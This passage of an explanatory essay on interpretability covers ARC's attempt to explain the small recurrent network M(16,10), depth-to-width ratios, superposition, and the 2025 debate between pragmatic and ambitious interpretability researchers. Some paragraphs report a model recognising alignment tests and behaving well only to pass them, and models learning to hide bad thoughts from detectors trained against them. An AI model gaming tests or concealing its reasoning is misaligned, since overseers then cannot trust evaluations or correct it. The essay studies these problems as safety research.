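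ARC's failure doesn't refute the matching sampling principle either, since the principle requires only that a suitable explanation exist. The principle's limits on the explanation's length and running time also leave a constant factor unspecified, so no single network could violate them.

### Averaging over many neurons

Cumulant propagation works on wide networks because each neuron adds up many activations, whose departures from a Gaussian distribution average out. Suppose the inputs to some ReLUs are independent standard Gaussians. Each output has a skewness, which measures how lopsided its distribution is, of about 1.64, while a Gaussian's is 0. The sum of n such outputs has a skewness of 1.64/√n, which is 0.41 for 16 neurons and 0.016 for 10,000, so it is much safer to treat the larger sum as Gaussian.

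The conjectured error limit for random MLPs also favors large networks. It is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. If we count the ten steps of M(16,10) as layers, L/n is 10/16, and raising K from 2 to 3 lowers (L/n)ᴷ only from 0.39 to 0.24. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n is 1/128, and the same change lowers (L/n)ᴷ from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Neither of these is a random MLP, so the formula may not apply to them, but it suggests that the ratio of depth to width matters more than size. The networks in Phase 2 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge have a ratio of 1/64, twice that of GPT-3, but only about a ten-thousandth as many weights. The Alignment Research Center treats random narrow MLPs as a separate problem, which it hadn't solved when it described its progress in 2025.

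A forum post, *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, suggests another reason why larger networks may be easier to interpret. A network with too few neurons to represent each thing separately has to compress several things into the same neuron. This might be part of the problem with M(16,10), which has six fewer neurons than ARC's handcrafted network. One could test this by training networks with 22 or more neurons on the task and checking whether they are easier to explain.

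Larger models have more neurons, but they also learn more, so they may be just as short of space. Researchers call it "superposition" when a network represents more things than it has neurons, and it remains a major obstacle to explaining large language models.

### Using the same weights at every step

M(16,10) may also be harder than its size suggests because it is recurrent. In a random MLP, each layer's weights are independent of everything in earlier layers, and an estimator can rely on this. A recurrent network uses the same weight matrix W at every step, so W soon multiplies activations that already depend on it.

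The effect is easiest to see with a single neuron and no ReLU. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight ten times, and the weights are standard Gaussians. The average square of the product of the weights is 1 if each step uses a new weight, but about 650 million if every step uses the same one, because an unusually large weight then increases the product at every step instead of just once. An estimator that treated the steps as independent would underestimate the average by that factor. The effect is much weaker in wide networks, where no single weight matters much, than in narrow ones like M(16,10).

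The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is more concerned about structure that arises by chance. It notes that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, which means that with the right weights and enough steps they can run any computer program. Suppose a random table of weights has a one in 1,000 chance of passing a certain number on unchanged. A recurrent network uses the same table at every step, so its chance of remembering the number for ten steps is also one in 1,000. An MLP has a different table in each layer, so its chance of passing the number through ten layers is 10⁻³⁰. An estimator can safely ignore this kind of memory in random MLPs, but if it did so in recurrent networks it would fail in about one in 1,000 cases, which could be enough to greatly increase its average error.

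This difficulty is also why ARC thinks solving random recurrent networks might be major progress towards the general problem. If a program has structure, a shorter program can probably rebuild it quickly. Suppose an estimator needed no explanation for any program that can't be shortened in this way. For every other program, the explanation could be the shorter program. The estimator would check that the shorter program rebuilds the original, then analyze the shorter one instead.

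Most random programs can't be compressed much, so ARC hopes that a method that works on average for random weights would work for all incompressible weights. Because a recurrent network's weights can encode any program, such a method could be extended to every other kind of network. ARC doesn't know whether an algorithm could find the compressed versions of compressible weights during training.

A transformer language model also applies the same weights at every position in a text, and each token it generates becomes part of its next input. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers has used the same weights at least 10,000 times. The dependence between steps that complicates M(16,10) therefore also occurs in large networks.

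### Structure that width doesn't remove

Averaging helps only with the parts of a network that behave as if they were random. If we combined the outputs of M(16,10) and a random network with a million neurons, cumulant propagation might handle the random part very well, but we would still have to explain M(16,10)'s 432 trained weights. A language model has learned a huge number of tasks and may contain many mechanisms at least as complicated as M(16,10).

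An estimator of average performance could ignore mechanisms that rarely matter, but one of these might cause a rare catastrophe. Depth makes the problem worse because each layer can build on what earlier layers learned in training. The conjectured error limit covers only random networks, so a small ratio of depth to width does not guarantee a small error on a trained one.

### Three meanings of "simple"

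People might call a network simple because it has few weights, because its task is easy, or because it works in an uncomplicated way. These often don't go together:

| Network | Weights | Task | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(16,10) | 432 | Second-largest of ten numbers | Clear for only a few of the 16 neurons |
| ARC's handcrafted network | 726 | Second-largest of ten numbers | Known, because ARC designed it |
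| Max-of-K transformer | 8,320 | Largest of four numbers | Gives most attention to the largest number and copies it |
| Random MLP with four hidden layers of width 256 | 327,680 | None | Nothing learned |

(The figure of 726 assumes that the handcrafted network has the same design as the trained one.)

Researchers have had more success with the last three networks than with M(16,10), although all three have more weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the standards differed. For example, the compact proofs for the Max-of-K transformer didn't have to beat sampling. But the comparison still shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty.

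Having few weights limits how long an explanation needs to be but doesn't make it easy to find. There are 2¹³⁸²⁴ binary strings as long as the weights of M(16,10), which is too many to search exhaustively.

An easy task doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, because training rewards correct answers, not simple mechanisms. The fourth step of the prerequisite argument is most plausible if the small network's mechanism is no more complicated than the language model's, but M(16,10)'s could be more complicated. A language model is large enough to do the same task in a more orderly way, though nobody has established that it does.

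### Pragmatic and ambitious researchers

Whether failure on small networks matters for large ones depends on whether we need a full explanation of a network. Interpretability researchers argued about this in late 2025, after Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer entire networks. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would instead focus on work it could test on current models and connect to specific safety goals.

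The main example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model was running. The measured rate then rose to about 8%.

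DeepMind's team had calculated the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little about the rest of the model. The team concludes that researchers can do important work without a deep understanding. It acknowledges that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behavior, but doubts that this happened.

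The team also gives several reasons why large models are hard to explain fully. Besides superposition, there is self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, so it is hard to measure what the disabled part did. Models also now work through long interactions and use tools, which makes the algorithms that researchers have to explain more complex. The team doesn't rule out success, and regards full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several".

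*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes toy models from its list of generally useful settings because they differ so much from the most advanced models that researchers might end up studying quirks that don't generalize. It also excludes GPT-2 Small, which has about 290,000 times as many weights as M(16,10). DeepMind's team accepts that some projects on such models are excellent, but wants them to have an especially convincing purpose and a good test of success. On this view, the failure to explain M(16,10) is no reason to worry about language models, and a success would be only weak evidence that anyone could explain language models.

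Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended full understanding in reply. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, where each one reveals a little and the overall picture can be misleading. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows directly what the program is doing. He thinks this direct view matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behavior, as when a model might be scheming. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

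Gao sees small networks as a step towards this goal. He hopes researchers will produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use what they learn to do the same for GPT-2. One commenter wanted to start with much smaller models, fully understanding those with one layer before moving on to two layers and then four. If progress has to happen in this order, failure on M(16,10) is a serious problem. But Gao's plan doesn't strictly require anyone to explain M(16,10), because his team trains new networks to be easy to interpret.

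Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding his field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. ARC's failure to match sampling on M(16,10) is consistent with Gao's point. The reliance on weaker tests also means that an impressive-looking explanation of a much larger network may have passed only one of those.

### Replies to both sides

One reply to Gao was that nobody can fully understand an AI that has absorbed so much detail about the world. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could change the answer. ARC avoids part of this objection, because no human has to understand its explanations and because it assumes there is no further structure until somebody finds some.

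However, the commenter had become less optimistic about heuristic arguments of this kind because of self-repair and "negative heads", which are parts of a transformer that work against the answer other parts support. Negative heads, which researchers have found in real language models, resemble the "anti-curve detector" that ARC had argued we have no reason to expect in an image network.

Another commenter defended full understanding, arguing that partial methods stop working when developers rely on them too heavily. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them. Developers who understood the model better could correct the cause of those thoughts instead. ARC's plan involves training a network against an estimated probability of catastrophe, so the estimate needs to stay reliable under that training.

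Some replies to DeepMind were about how science progresses. One commenter argued that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have done so. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the pragmatic view appealing but "quietly broken".

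David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, also defended curiosity. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) recounts the history of Venetian glassmaking and compares a 17th-century upheaval in the industry to the present state of interpretability. His group, Bau Lab, still works with small networks. Its *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a monthly series of challenges to work out the algorithm that a small network has learned. In one, the network counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

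A third reply cast doubt on DeepMind's preference for realistic settings. Future AI systems may detect when people are testing them and may scheme, so researchers could learn more from a model they have deliberately given these traits than from an ordinary current one. This supports using artificial test cases, but not necessarily tiny ones such as M(16,10), which can't scheme.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fit neatly on either side. It wants a full explanation of every network, which is more ambitious than anything Gao proposes. But ARC says that it cares more about uses such as low probability estimation than about understanding for its own sake, and that partial success could be useful. Its challenge also has the objective measure of success that DeepMind asks for. ARC and DeepMind would probably still disagree about whether success on M(16,10) would bring anyone closer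 to a safe language model.

### What has carried over to larger networks

Some discoveries in small networks have carried over to large ones. An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. Anthropic's researchers described induction heads in two-layer transformers in 2021, and later reported evidence of them in much larger models. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery also led to better state space models, which are an alternative to transformers. But an induction head is one mechanism, so finding it in a large model explains only a small part of what the model does.

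Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into a few features from a long list, had a more mixed record. Much of the interest in them came from 2023 work on a one-layer transformer. Google DeepMind reports that the method did not fail when researchers applied it to the most advanced models, and that it helped reveal unexpected things, such as whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

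Autoencoders didn't lead to a complete description, though. Replacing a network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them still introduces significant error, and there is no sign that this error will disappear. It isn't just noise, because larger autoencoders represent concepts that were part of the error in smaller ones. DeepMind's team had also predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

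The ranking of estimation methods can also change as networks get deeper. This happened with ITGIS and MHIS in Wu and Hilton's experiment, and with cumulant propagation and sampling in ARC's contest. In both cases, someone who had tested only the smallest networks would have chosen the wrong method for deeper ones.

The failures on small and large networks look similar. DeepMind's team thinks that large networks have some clear structure, which accounts for most of interpretability's successes, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on the messy part. Likewise, ARC found simple formulas for five of M(16,10)'s neurons but could do little with the other 11. This suggests that the messiness isn't only a result of size or of learning from human text, though one small network isn't enough to show that the cause is the same.

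### Explanations that researchers checked again

A wrong or incomplete explanation of a small network is a poor basis for explaining a larger one. Checks of published explanations have so far had mixed results. Researchers working on compact proofs found that the 2023 account of group networks had missed much of their structure, while the account of modular addition mainly lacked an explanation of the ReLU layer. ARC's formulas for three neurons in M(16,10) matched a reader's measurements.

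Explanations of language models' behavior have had gaps too. In 2022, researchers described how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Ann met Bob, Bob gave a book to". Gao notes that they needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't try to explain the MLP layers. His team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and tests the explanations slightly more strictly.

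Gao's team trained new networks whose mechanisms are easier to isolate, so its work doesn't provide a simpler explanation of GPT-2 Small. Gao guesses the technique could be extended to existing models. Even in the new networks, neurons chosen at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in the mechanisms his team isolated.
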